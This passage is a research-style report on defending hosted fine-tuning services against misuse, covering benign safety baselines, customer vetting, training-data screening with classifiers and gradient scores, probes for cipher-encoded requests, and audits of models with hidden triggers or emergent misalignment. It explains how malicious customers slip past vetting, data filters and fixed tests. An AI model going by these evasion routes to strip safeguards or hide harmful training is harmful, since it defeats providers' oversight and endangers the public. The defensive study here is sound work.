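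Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found the same effect in a model that handles images and text. They trained Gemma3-4B on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures and subjects. A judge model scored its answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for text-only questions. Before this training, the model averaged 1.4 on the image questions. These averages use the worst of three answers to each question, so they overstate what a user would usually see.

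With a much smaller LoRA adapter, the trained model scored 39.1 on image questions but only 1.2 on text, so it would have seemed normal on a text-only test. Gulati and Raval report that a training file with just 10% harmful examples also produced a score of 39.1. The paper gives the same average and margin of error for both experiments, so one of the results may be a mistake.

The training data contained something plainly bad, so this is not incidental drift. It matters for a baseline because innocent customers can have bad data too, like the game studio with abusive chats in its file or the medical-software company with the poisoned dataset. The provider therefore needs to know how often models trained on clean data give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. If they almost never do, such answers suggest a problem in the data, but they don't identify who put it there.

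### From small open models to hosted ones

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with one to eight billion parameters that researchers trained on their own machines. A hosted service may add safety examples to the customer's data, choose gentler training settings or filter the finished model's answers, and outsiders can't see which of these it does.

In 2025, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs. Both resulting models were less harmful than the starting model. Two years earlier, Qi and colleagues had found that the same datasets made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service by then, but they could not separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the training. Outsiders will find it hard to learn more this way. Partway through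 the experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions.

Results from one small 2025 model show that ordinary training may not reduce safety and may even improve it, but they can't establish that this is true of every hosted service. On a service where it is true, a model reaching 30% after a summarising job would be much more unusual than the same result on an unprotected Llama.

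Larger models may also lose less safety. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained larger Qwen3 models on the riskiest examples, harmful compliance reached 55.1% at 14 billion parameters and 28.9% at 32 billion. But they chose those examples using the eight-billion-parameter model, so the examples may have suited the 32-billion-parameter model less well. Guo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings hold for the largest models.

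The results probably carry over best to the open-weight models that Microsoft and Thinking Machines host, particularly where the customer controls the training procedure. Dubiński and colleagues have also produced emergent misalignment in two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A provider has to test its own service to find out how much ordinary training weakens a closed model's refusals.

### Building a baseline

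A provider could build a baseline by recording how the model's safety changed in many fine-tuning jobs that the provider has good reason to believe were benign.

1. Fix the starting model and the settings. Jobs belong in the same baseline only if they share the exact version of the starting model, the training method and roughly the same learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. Any safeguards that the service normally applies should stay on.
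2. Collect benign jobs that resemble what customers order. Public datasets are a start, but Alpaca and Dolly resemble few real businesses. Jobs from established customers who agree to take part would be better. Someone has to read samples of the data, because a malicious or poisoned job in the baseline would make real attacks look normal.
3. Group the jobs by task, by language and by whether they use text, images or speech. It is also worth recording how often the starting model refuses the customer's own training requests. A medical or security job with many such requests needs comparison jobs that have them too.
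4. Repeat some of the jobs with different random seeds. This shows how much of the spread is chance.
5. Test every model before and after training in exactly the same way, with the same requests, system message and judge. The tests should include several sets of harmful requests, some from the customer's field, and ordinary questions that could reveal emergent misalignment. They should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.
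6. Keep the full list of results for each group and each test, not just an average.

The step on language has the least research behind it. Guo and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues worked only in English, so their figures don't cover a customer who trains a model in German or Thai. The provider should test such a model in both English and the customer's language. It also needs to check that the judge model detects refusals in that language, since missed refusals would make every such customer look dangerous.

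To compare a new job with its group, the provider can count the baseline jobs that lost at least as much safety. If k of the n jobs did, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

estimates how often a benign job of that kind would do as badly. Suppose that the insurer's summariser reaches a harmful compliance rate of 30%, from a starting rate of 2%, and the provider has 40 jobs in each group. The figures below are invented.

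| Baseline group | Median rate after training | Highest rate | Jobs at 30% or above | p for a model at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising, English | 4% | 11% | 0 of 40 | 1/41, or 2.4% |
| Summarising, German | 9% | 33% | 2 of 40 | 3/41, or 7.3% |
| Medical questions, English | 18% | 41% | 9 of 40 | 10/41, or 24.4% |

The same 30% is beyond anything in the English summarising group, unusual in the German one, and ordinary among the medical jobs. A provider that used a single baseline for all customers would tend to flag medical customers because of their subject, and might miss a malicious customer pretending to train an English summariser.

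The formula also shows how many jobs a baseline needs. With 40 jobs, p can never fall below 2.4%, however extreme the new model is. A provider needs at least 100 benign jobs in a group to call a result rarer than one in a hundred. Rerunning one file with 100 different seeds can't replace them, because it measures variation within a single job rather than differences between customers. Few providers will have 100 comparable jobs for every task and language, so they may have to merge similar groups and accept a rougher comparison.

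The coding results for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B also suggest that a baseline applies only to the starting model it was measured on. If the provider keeps the benign files and has permission to reuse them, it can measure a new baseline by fine-tuning a new model on them before opening that model to customers.

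## Vetting the customer before training

A provider can compare a fine-tuned model with a baseline only after training. Before the job starts, it can ask who the customer is, what the model is for, how the customer will pay and what qualifications the customer's staff hold, and it can check the account's past activity. This information is more useful for tracing a customer afterwards than for working out what the customer intends.

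### What each answer can establish

The invented marketing agency, which wants a model that writes password-stealing emails, could give satisfactory answers to most of these questions without forging anything.

| What the provider asks for | What a true answer establishes | Why the agency could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A real person is behind the account | The owner has a genuine passport |
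| Business registration | The organisation exists and has a legal address | The agency is a registered company |
| Stated purpose | What the customer is willing to put in writing | "Persuasive email" is normal work for a marketing agency |
| Payment | Somebody is paying with a working card or account | A small job can cost less than a dollar |
| Account history | Nobody has caught this account misusing the service | The agency can run a few ordinary jobs first |
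| Professional credentials | Outsiders recognise the staff as competent | Few providers would ask a marketing agency for any |

An identity document helps most after the provider has caught someone. The provider then knows whom to ban, and that person can't easily verify a second account. This may deter some customers, but not those who expect to go unnoticed.

Only the stated purpose bears directly on intent, but it is also the easiest answer to invent. It becomes useful later, when the provider can compare it with the data. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. One suggested topic is how to build safeguards that withstand both deliberate attempts to remove them and ordinary training, so an honest grantee might well train a model to stop refusing. Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research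 Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), applicants must submit a research proposal and may spend the credits only on that research. The company therefore has the proposal before the job runs, and a job that doesn't fit it would stand out.

### What providers ask for now

OpenAI has required identity checks for reinforcement fine-tuning but not for supervised fine-tuning. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that the company would ask organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use certain future models. Later that year, OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini only to verified organisations, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. But McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that any paying customer could use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, the same method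 Qi and colleagues had used to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents.

*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how one user easily passed the identity check. Someone on the account uploaded photographs of their ID and face, and OpenAI accepted them immediately. The post adds that an account might also need a certain usage tier, but that spending $1,000 was enough to reach tier 5. Spending that much would be harder for a student than for a criminal group.

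According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business that wants to use certain products and models may have to supply its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, and explain how it plans to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI may check this information against official records and screen the business for risk.

OpenAI now accepts new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that have trained models before and used them recently, so in effect it relies on account history. It gives no safety reason for this rule, which would make a poor safety check because it excludes every honest newcomer but keeps a malicious customer who started early enough.

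Microsoft requires fine-tuning customers to have a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, which they can create for free. This approach is fairly open, but access to GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning is gated.

Thinking Machines dropped its initial vetting quickly. Its Tinker service began as a private beta in October 2025, and organisations had to contact the company for access, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product*. The company vetted users during the beta and said that automated safeguards would follow. It opened the service to everyone about ten weeks later, on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the announcement, *Tinker*, the company told readers to sign up and did not mention vetting.

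Customers now accept Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) with a click, declaring that they are not on a sanctions list and agreeing not to hide their identity or sell their access keys without permission. The company reserves the right to monitor use and customer data, by automated or manual review, but does not have to. It may well run automated safeguards, but the terms do not require any.

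Breaking such terms is weak evidence of malice. They forbid customers to upload legally protected data, including health and financial information, so the insurer could break them by uploading its 5,000 claim reports. A separate policy for the company's own models, Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), is closer to a rule about intent. It bans removing safeguards only when the purpose is to do something else the policy prohibits. The moderation firm might still break it, because it also prohibits generating content that dehumanises people, with no exception for testing a filter.

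### Tiered access

A provider that fully investigated every customer would lose most of them, and an investigation is hardly justified for the insurer's summariser. Providers usually offer tiered access instead, in which customers supply more evidence to get a more capable model or looser safeguards. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which relaxes the safeguards on Claude models for security professionals. Every tier requires proof of identity and a description of the work.

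| Tier | Who it is for | Further evidence | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work, such as analysing malware | For organisations, business registration details | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with permission, to test them | Proof of experience, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
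| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Approval covers only independent research and work on the customer's own systems and products. A firm that serves clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers prompt the model. Without these limits, a vetted firm could pass its access on to people nobody has vetted.

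OpenAI's programme also has three levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about a known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code that exploits the flaw. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote a demonstration exploit but declined to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, built a tool for attacking live systems and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI trained that model mainly to be more permissive, not to be much better at hacking.

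These programmes cover the use of models that Anthropic and OpenAI have trained, and neither company describes them as covering models that customers train. Anthropic's programme is most restricted on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon offers fine-tuning of Claude. Anthropic normally requires that people can review automated safety flags, but Bedrock does not yet support this, so only organisations exempt from its data-retention rules can join there.

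The programmes may still help a provider judge fine-tuning jobs. A security firm that can get a permissive model by applying for it has less reason to train one. If most such firms apply, a larger share of those that remove the safeguards through fine-tuning instead will be malicious, and the provider can reasonably ask them why they didn't apply. This applies only to cybersecurity, though. Neither programme helps a content-moderation firm that needs a model to write threats, so fine-tuning may be its only option.

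A provider could also apply tiers to fine-tuning directly. The insurer might need only an ordinary account to train a summariser, while the moderation firm would have to show that it operates a filter, name the staff who will use the model and agree not to offer it to others. These conditions would limit the damage if the provider had misjudged the firm, though they wouldn't prove good intent.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access to a new model in tiers. A limited group would first use the model through the company's servers, followed by the public, with monitoring. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Hosted fine-tuning comes between ordinary use and publication. It allows more misuse than ordinary use, but the company can still monitor customers and revoke access.

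Thinking Machines proposes letting vetted defenders fine-tune a model before its weights are public. It argues that defenders need this access because some useful defences come from fine-tuning. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The company acknowledges that wider access also lets more people misuse the model. It has not yet published the criteria for moving between the proposal's stages or for deciding who counts as a vetted defender, so the proposal offers little help in judging a doubtful applicant.

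### Stolen accounts and missing documents

Providers publish the requirements for their customer checks but rarely the results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so it is hard to know how much to trust a customer who passes. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply to train a model, 10 of them malicious, and the provider rejects 4 of the malicious applicants and 50 honest ones. Most of the rejected applicants are then honest, and 6 of the 946 accepted are malicious, so the malicious share has fallen only from 1% to about 0.6%.

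Some malicious customers get through by using someone else's identity. Requiring a selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport, but does little against a friend or paid stand-in who verifies the account and hands it over. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so an attacker needs a new helper for each one.

An attacker can also take over an account that has already passed vetting. Vetted accounts are more tempting targets because the most trusted ones have the loosest safeguards. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to protect their accounts with a login method that resists phishing, so a fake website cannot capture their credentials. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys.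 On a fine-tuning service, someone with a stolen key could order a job in an honest firm's name. The firm's good record would make the job look safer than it was, and any ban would fall on the firm instead of the attacker.

Honest people fail these checks too. OpenAI doesn't accept student cards, photocopies or digital identity cards, and the ID must come from a supported country. Staff cannot override a result, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions. On OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of a physical ID and said the organisation could not try again. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user was locked out of verification because of a language mismatch in a document and planned to take "an alternative route". Two complaints can't show how common such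 failures are, but an honest customer who opens a second account after failing verification will look much like a banned customer trying to return.

Credential requirements exclude a different group. Anthropic has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms that lack a recognised accreditation. Such a firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two or more testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference, test report or contract. This excludes skilled testers who work alone and firms less than a year old. Anthropic softens this by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days and granting a lower tier while it considers a higher one.

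### When a rejected customer can download an unsafe model

A malicious customer who fails the checks may not need the service. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public in May 2026, found that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. New tools can do this automatically in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 could do it.

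The count covers uploaded models but doesn't measure how many people use them or for what. Michigan Public reports that one person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. Schwartz also pointed to legitimate uses, such as catching criminals and researching cybersecurity, so having one of these models is not good evidence of malice either.

Vetting achieves more when the provider's model is much better than the best one a rejected customer can download. The *International AI Safety Report*, cited by NPR, put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. That gap hardly matters for the marketing agency, because a downloaded model can already write a convincing email. It matters more for someone who wants to find and exploit new software flaws, because the newest closed models have a real advantage at that task. Vetting customers for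 access to those models could delay such a person by several months, giving defenders time to repair their systems.

When a provider's model is open-weight, a rejected customer can still download it and mainly loses the use of the provider's hardware. That loss can be a real obstacle with Kimi K2, which Thinking Machines offers on Tinker, because the model has a trillion parameters, far too many for a $400 laptop. It is hardly an obstacle with a small Llama model, so a strict identity check there would mostly exclude honest people who lack the right documents.

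Thinking Machines used similar reasoning before publishing the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. These versions provided no more help than existing open-weight models did, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. The result suggests that strict vetting of customers who fine-tune these two models would also prevent little harm, but this would not hold for a model much more capable than any that people could already download.

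Vetting also matters more when customers can download the trained model. Thinking Machines lets Tinker customers download the weights they have trained from certain open models. The company cannot monitor or withdraw a model after that, so it has to rely on what it learned about the customer and on any checks it made of the data and the trained model.

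## Screening the training data

Once a customer uploads a training file, the provider can check the content of each example, compare the whole file with the task the customer described, or estimate how much each example would weaken the model's safety.

### Checking examples one at a time

The simplest check is a content classifier, a model that sorts text into categories of harm. Microsoft runs one before training starts. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists the categories as violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft's content filters grade each as safe, low, medium or high in severity.

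If a file contains harmful content above Microsoft's fixed severity threshold, the fine-tuning job fails. The customer is not charged and gets a message listing the categories of harmful content and requesting corrected data. Customers cannot change the threshold, even if they have permission to loosen the filters on a deployed model. Ayala (2025) reported this in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* after the check rejected violent examples needed to train a classifier.

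The results of a check like this depend heavily on which harms it covers. The malicious marketing agency's password-stealing emails fit none of the four categories, so its job could pass. The moderation firm is legitimate, but the threats and abuse in its data match the violence and hate categories, so its job would probably fail.

Microsoft says it doesn't store training data as part of this evaluation. That protects confidential files, but unless the company keeps the data for some other purpose, it can't compare a rejected file with its replacement, which is one of the better ways to judge a customer's intent.

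OpenAI's rule is broader. It blocks a file that contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or "attempts to create model outputs that violate OpenAI's usage policies", according to a rejection message a customer quoted in the developer forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. A file on its own can only show what a model would learn from it, even though the word "attempts" suggests intent. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged hardly anything in this customer's file, so the fine-tuning check is probably stricter or looks for something else.

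"Too many" in the message could mean a number of examples or a share of the file. The game studio has several hundred bad chats among 40,000, or roughly 1%. The smallest harmful file that Qi and colleagues used had ten examples, all of them bad. A limit of 50 harmful examples would reject the studio's file and accept the ten-example one, while a limit of 5% would do the opposite. A provider would need both limits to reject both files.

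A provider can also use a language model to check each example against written instructions. In 2023 OpenAI said that it passed training data through its moderation classifier and a second system powered by GPT-4. A language model can use more context than a classifier with fixed categories. For example, the provider can specify that the customer runs a poisons helpline, so that the model doesn't flag every mention of a lethal dose.

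The instructions have to fit the customer, though. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate training examples from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They told it to give a 2 to mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer, and a 4 to detailed advice of that kind that could lead to harm. Those ratings may be sensible for a general chatbot, but they would make an honest law firm's training file score as less safe than a file of recipes.

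### Judging the file as a whole

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed that checks on single examples cannot catch every misuse of a fine-tuning service. A provider therefore also has to judge the dataset as a whole. The conference version, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, recommends research into defences that work across many examples.

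The provider could summarise the file and compare the summary with the purpose the customer gave during vetting. To do this, it could group similar examples, have a language model describe each group, and record the group's size. A reviewer would then check whether each group belongs in a file for the stated task. There is little published evidence on how well this method works alone. The auditing agents that Egler and colleagues tested also inspect the dataset, but as part of a longer investigation.

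The summary should draw on the whole file, because a small sample can miss what matters. If k of the N examples in a file are harmful, a random sample of n examples misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 400 of the game studio's 40,000 chats are harmful, a sample of 100 chats contains none of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains none 5% of the time. If a stranger has planted ten answers in a medical file of 5,000, a sample of 300 misses all ten more than half the time.

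The table compares what a four-category classifier and a good summary might find in the files of the five invented customers.

| Customer | Classifier with Microsoft's four categories | Summary compared with the stated task |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing agency | Probably nothing | The file fits "persuasive email", but many messages pose as banks and ask for passwords |
| Moderation firm | Violence and hate | The file fits, provided that the firm explained its purpose |
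| Game studio | The threats, but not the advice on fraud | Most chats are about the game, and a small group is not |
| Insurer | Perhaps some descriptions of injuries | The file fits |
| Medical-software company | Only planted answers that fall into the four categories | Most questions come from patients, and a small group does not belong |

The summary does better with the agency and the moderation firm because it takes the customer's explanation into account. It can't show who is responsible for a group that doesn't belong, so the game studio and the medical-software company would get similar results, although one was careless and the other was the victim of a stranger. A more careful agency could also choose a cover story that fits its data better.

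In a reinforcement learning job, the provider can examine the grader as well as the prompts. In April 2026 Microsoft added GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it to the models customers can use as graders. A customer who uses a language model as a grader has to describe in words what it should reward, so a grader that rewards dangerous answers may be fairly easy to recognise. If the grader is a program, the provider could take much longer to work out what it rewards.

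### Scoring examples by how they move the weights

Content checks are bad at detecting incidental drift because data such as the insurer's claim reports can weaken a model's refusals without containing anything harmful. Two methods published in 2026 try to predict this effect by calculating how each training example would change the model's weights.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built their score on the harmful direction along which they had tracked the weights during training. They added a safety direction, taken from a copy that they trained to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Suppose that one training step on example z would change the model's m-th weight matrix by ΔWₘ(z). The example's risk score is

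SQSD(z) = Σₘ [ΔWₘ(z) / |ΔWₘ(z)|] · (dₘ − sₘ)

where dₘ and sₘ are the harmful and safe directions for that matrix, scaled to length 1. The score is high when the step points towards the harmful model and away from the safe one. Dividing by the size of the step stops short answers from getting high scores merely because they tend to produce larger steps.

The score also has a simpler interpretation. If we ignore the scaling and measure both directions from the same starting weights, a first-order approximation gives

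score ≈ η [L_safe(z) − L_harmful(z)]

Here η is the learning rate, and the two Ls are the errors of the safe and harmful copies on the example. An example therefore scores high when the harmful copy gives the example's answer a higher probability than the safe copy does, which can happen even if the answer is harmless.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this score to pick out the riskiest and safest Dolly examples. They also trained models on three groups with scores in between, and repeated the test with Alpaca and with other models. For comparison, they ranked the examples with a reward model, which rates how unsafe the text itself looks.

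| Group of 1,000 examples | Qwen3-8B on Dolly, risk score | Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, risk score | Qwen3-8B on Dolly, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 71.3% | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| Second | 29.5% | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| Third | 10.2% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Safest | 2.5% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

With the risk score, harmful compliance fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 experiments, compared with one of six with the reward model. But the reward model was nearly as good at finding the extremes, with harmful compliance differing by an average of 43.8 percentage points between its riskiest and safest groups, against 49.9 for the risk score. Some of the danger in these supposedly harmless datasets is apparently visible in the text.

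Scores from one model also worked on another, which could save a provider a lot of computation. When the researchers used Llama's scores to choose training data for Qwen, Qwen's harmful compliance was 42.5% after training on the riskiest group and 1.6% after training on the safest. When they used Qwen's scores to choose data for Llama, the figures were 79.6% and 28.0%, so even the "safest" examples weakened Llama's safety considerably.

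These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The score depends on the calculation's starting weights, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues normally chose the checkpoint whose safety was most sensitive to further changes in the weights. In three of the 12 experiments, they used a lower-ranked checkpoint because scores from the top one didn't consistently predict the damage. They had to train models on the ranked data and test them to find this out, which a provider can't do for every new customer before deciding whether to train a model.

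### Comparing gradients with those of unsafe responses

Reddy and colleagues compare the gradient of each training example with the gradients of responses already known to be unsafe. Examples with similar gradients push the weights in similar directions, so a training example may weaken safety if its gradient resembles that of an unsafe response, even if the two texts have nothing in common.

Full gradients for a large dataset would take up far too much space. The researchers therefore compress the gradient at each layer ℓ into two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity between a training example x and an unsafe response t is

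s(x, t) = Σ_ℓ [u_ℓ(x) · u_ℓ(t)] [v_ℓ(x) · v_ℓ(t)]

For instance, if the two u lists have a product of 0.9 at some layer and the two v lists have a product of 0.5, that layer adds 0.45 to the total. An example's score is its average similarity to a set of unsafe responses.

Reddy and colleagues first tried this on emergent misalignment. They collected clearly misaligned answers to non-programming questions from each of two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They then measured how similar the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples were to the gradients of those answers. The similarity score separated insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model, but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

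The same test, run on the models as they were before the insecure-code training, gave AUROCs of 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance. The method could detect the connection between the code and the misaligned answers only after the models had been trained on the code. It might therefore help a provider trace which examples corrupted a model, but on this evidence it would not have picked out the insecure code in advance.

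It worked better as a filter against general loss of safety. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe responses. The scoring took about an hour on eight H100 processors because they used a small model and calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained four models on the rest. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under an automated attack designed to overcome refusals, averaged over three training runs.

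| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% rated least safe by a language model removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% with the highest gradient scores removed | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering gave the lowest rate for every model. In a second test, where the attack was spread over a conversation, it lowered the rate by 3 to 7 points compared with training on all the data.

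The 20% quota unfairly made the language model look almost useless in this comparison. The model removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different parts of the dataset, including maths, coding and science. Reddy and colleagues take the even rates for maths as evidence that it judged only surface content. More likely, it rated few examples as unsafe, and the researchers, who broke ties at random, filled the rest of the quota with safe ones. When they removed only 10% of the data, Llama-3.2-1B's harmful compliance rate was 35.0% with the language model's ratings and 33.7% with gradient scores, a difference that could be chance. Gradient scores had an advantage only at 20%, when there were apparently no more examples that the language model had rated as unsafe left to remove.

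Removing a fifth of the data made the models only slightly less useful. On six tests of general knowledge, instruction following, coding, maths and medicine, no model's average score fell by more than about one point compared with training on the full dataset. The largest loss was on school maths problems, where Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 68.5% to 67.5%. Olmo refused slightly more harmless requests (51.1%, up from 49.5%). Qwen's instruction-following score rose by as much as nine points, but it rose almost as much when data was removed at random, so the filter probably didn't cause the improvement.

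Removing more data was counterproductive. At 40%, Llama-3.2-1B's harmful compliance rate was 39.0%, slightly higher than with no filtering at all.

Removing 20% of the examples may hurt performance more on a customer's data than it did on Tulu 3. Tulu 3 has nearly a million examples on many subjects, so the remaining 80% can make up for most of what is lost. The insurer has 5,000 examples of one task, and removing 1,000 of them could eliminate every example of some types of claim. The poisons helpline's highest-scoring examples might well be the answers it wanted the model to learn. Reddy and colleagues did not test small, specialised files like these.

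### Why a high score calls for a warning

Both methods predict how training on an example will affect the model. Neither study compared malicious customers with honest ones, and a high score on harmless data does not indicate malice.

One of the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed consisted of the greeting "hi" and the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Others were simple Python exercises, arithmetic word problems, and transcripts in which a program crashed and the model tried again. The filter also removed 39.4% of a part of the dataset that includes refusals of harmful requests. A customer who added refusals to protect the model might therefore get a worse score. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but stress that they have found only a pattern, not a cause.

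Different scores can also disagree about the same data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested an older gradient method on Dolly with Qwen3-8B. Training on the group it ranked riskiest led to a harmful compliance rate of only 3.5%, compared with 38.7% for its middle group. Neither of the 2026 studies tested the other's method, so it isn't clear which method a provider should prefer. A provider should at least check that a score predicts damage on its own service before using it to warn customers.

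In its warning, the provider should say that the file is likely to weaken the model's refusals, without suggesting that the customer did anything wrong. The provider could also offer to remove some examples or to mix in safety examples. Mixing in safety examples may be better for a small file, because the customer keeps all of its data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal after a 100-example job.

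Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious customer could use the scores of individual examples to select the most damaging data, which is a reason not to show customers those scores. If the provider adds the safety examples itself, an honest customer benefits without seeing the scores.

### Detecting disguised content after training

Some malicious customers disguise harmful content so that neither a classifier nor a human reader recognises it. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues studied defences against one kind of disguise, encoded text. Their benchmark, CIFR, includes seven harmful fine-tuning jobs and ordinary ones such as answering general questions, working with protein data and imitating a larger model. They ran these jobs on Llama-3.1-70B.

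The most successful defence was an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the trained model's internal activity to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful. Because the probe runs while the model is in use, it can't reject a file before training, but it could catch harmful requests that couldn't be predicted from the file.

The probes detected over 99% of the disguised harmful requests on average, and at least 96.8% for every type of disguise. They also worked on types that were absent from their own training data. OpenAI's public moderation classifier detected almost none of these requests. A separate language model, explicitly told to watch for disguised messages, detected between 46% and 100%, depending on the type.

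The 99% figure comes with a false positive rate that Youstra and colleagues describe only as low to moderate, which could still mean many false alarms on a service with thousands of ordinary customers. In the jobs that taught a model to use encoded text, every test request was harmful, so a probe could do well partly by recognising the encoding. The benchmark can't show whether the probe would also flag a customer who used similar text for a harmless purpose.

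The researchers also didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on disguised requests, and adding even one family of disguises to the training data helped a great deal. A provider that relied on probes would probably have to retrain them as new disguises appeared.

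## Auditing the trained model

A training file only suggests what a model might learn. Once training ends, the provider can send the finished model harmful requests and compare its answers with the starting model's. OpenAI and Microsoft run fixed safety tests after training. Researchers have also tried auditing agents (language models that use tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and give it a risk score) and methods that compare a model's weights or internal activity before and after training.

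### Fixed safety tests

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions, propaganda and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed.

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm as in its data check. Again, customers can't change the thresholds and don't pay for a job that fails. The service records only whether the model is deployable, so Microsoft can't use these results to build a baseline or to see whether a customer's second attempt came closer to passing than the first.

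Both tests measure only the effect of training, so the insurer's summariser and the marketing agency's email model would get the same result if they gave the same harmful answers. The moderation firm's model would probably fail too, because the firm trained it to write threats and abuse. Neither company's guide gives the thresholds or the share of customers whose models fail.

A fixed test can also pass a model that is unsafe only under special conditions. Egler and colleagues published an audit report on each of the 13 models in their study, eight malicious and five benign. Most of the reports on malicious models give two rates of compliance with harmful requests, one from an ordinary test and one from a test that copied conditions from the training file, such as the system message in its examples.

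| Class of model | Ordinary test | Conditions from the training file |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with a particular system message (two models) | 0.7% and 10.0% | 31.3% and 84.0% |
| A few harmful examples in a large benign file | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Encoded requests and answers (two models) | 14.3%; not reported for the other | 34.7% and 48.7% |
| Insecure code | 11% | not reported |
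| Harmless-looking data from a misaligned model | 4.3% | not reported |
| Benign (five models) | 1.7% to 7.3% | not reported |

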